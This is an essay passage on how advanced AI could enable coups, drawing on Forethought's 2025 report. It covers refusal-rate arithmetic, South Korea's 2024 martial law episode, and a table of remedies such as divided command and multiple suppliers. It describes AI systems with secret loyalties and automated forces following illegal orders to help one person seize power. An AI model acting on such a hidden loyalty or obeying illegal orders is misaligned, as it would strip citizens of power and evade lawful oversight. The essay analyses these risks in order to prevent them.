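Citizens could lose influence gradually while elections continue for decades, but a coup could end elections in a day. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that advanced AI would make coups easier because their leaders would need fewer human supporters. Even dictators now rely on soldiers to use force and on civil servants to carry out orders. If AI did both jobs and obeyed one person, that person would not need anyone else's cooperation.

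Soldiers' ability to refuse orders mattered in South Korea on 3 December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Commanders later testified that they had received orders to drag legislators out, but the troops did not do so. The legislators voted to end martial law, and Yoon gave way within hours. Refusal doesn't always work, though. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing, but his superiors replaced him and the army went in.

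Suppose a coup needs ten military units, and each commander has an independent 30 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that all ten obey is 0.7 to the tenth power, or about 3 per cent. If one AI system controlled all ten units and had the same 30 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that they all obey would be 70 per cent. If the system refused illegal orders 99 per cent of the time, that chance would fall to 1 per cent, lower than with human commanders. Automated forces are therefore dangerous mainly if they are loyal to a person instead of the law, or if their loyalty to the law is unreliable.

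Forethought describes how such loyalty could arise without anyone plotting it. During a military crisis, officials hurry to buy robots and train them to obey both the law and the head of state, but don't specify which comes first. The robots might then follow an illegal order from the head of state.

A model with a secret loyalty could serve a developer's leaders in the same way. A few people could also keep the most capable models for themselves and use them to plan a coup or hack into the army's existing weapons. They might not need to control the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed out. All this requires AI well beyond what existed when Forethought published its report in April 2025, and armies would also have to trust it with weapons.

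### What each remedy would protect

The remedies protect different parts of people's bargaining power, so a government that adopts one can leave the others exposed.

| Remedy | What it would protect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI that helps workers instead of replacing them | The state's need for people's work and taxes | Companies will switch if full automation is cheaper |
| Broad ownership of AI | An income that doesn't depend on wages | Owners rely on the state to enforce their rights |
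| Stronger elections and human review of official decisions | Citizens' legal power over a state that doesn't need them | Reviewers may approve whatever the AI recommends |
| Privacy technology | People's ability to organise | Criminals and tax evaders can use it too |
| Legal limits on military AI | Soldiers' ability to refuse orders | Armies fear losing to rivals without limits |
| Divided command and several suppliers | The need for many people or systems to agree to a coup | Systems with the same flaw could fail together |

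Drago and Laine favour AI that makes people more productive. They also want other defences against AI-assisted attacks, so that governments have less reason to centralise AI for security. Their approach targets an early step in the argument, since a state that still needs workers has reason to invest in them. But it depends on companies forgoing cheaper automation, possibly forever. Kulveit and colleagues expect such restrictions to be stopgaps, because the more money a rule costs companies and states, the harder they will try to get round it.

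Owning AI might protect people's incomes without protecting their influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who owned much of the country's wealth when industrialisation began but still lost power to industrialists. Ordinary shareholders would start from a much weaker position. They would have more bargaining power if they also controlled something the state couldn't easily replace, such as the computers that ran its models, but small shareholders rarely do.

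Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass a token tax before they lose the incentive to look after their people. The timing makes sense because voters have more bargaining power while the economy still needs their work. But a tax by itself only secures money for the government. The law would protect citizens better if it also gave them a right to part of the revenue that they could enforce in court.

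To prevent coups, Forethought recommends buying military AI from several suppliers and ensuring that no one person directs enough of it to seize power. In the earlier example, one system with a 30 per cent chance of refusing would obey 70 per cent of the time, while three such systems, if independent, would all obey 34 per cent of the time. The benefit disappears if all three suppliers train their systems to put the president's orders first.

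Divided command is harder to reconcile with the US Constitution, which makes the president commander in chief of all the armed forces. Congress could instead require military AI to refuse clearly illegal orders and keep human crews in the units around the capital. Forethought also wants developers to write rules against coups into their government contracts. Such rules would be compatible with the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use", since a coup is illegal, but someone must decide in time whether an order is lawful. If only the president's lawyers decide, the rules give little protection against the president.
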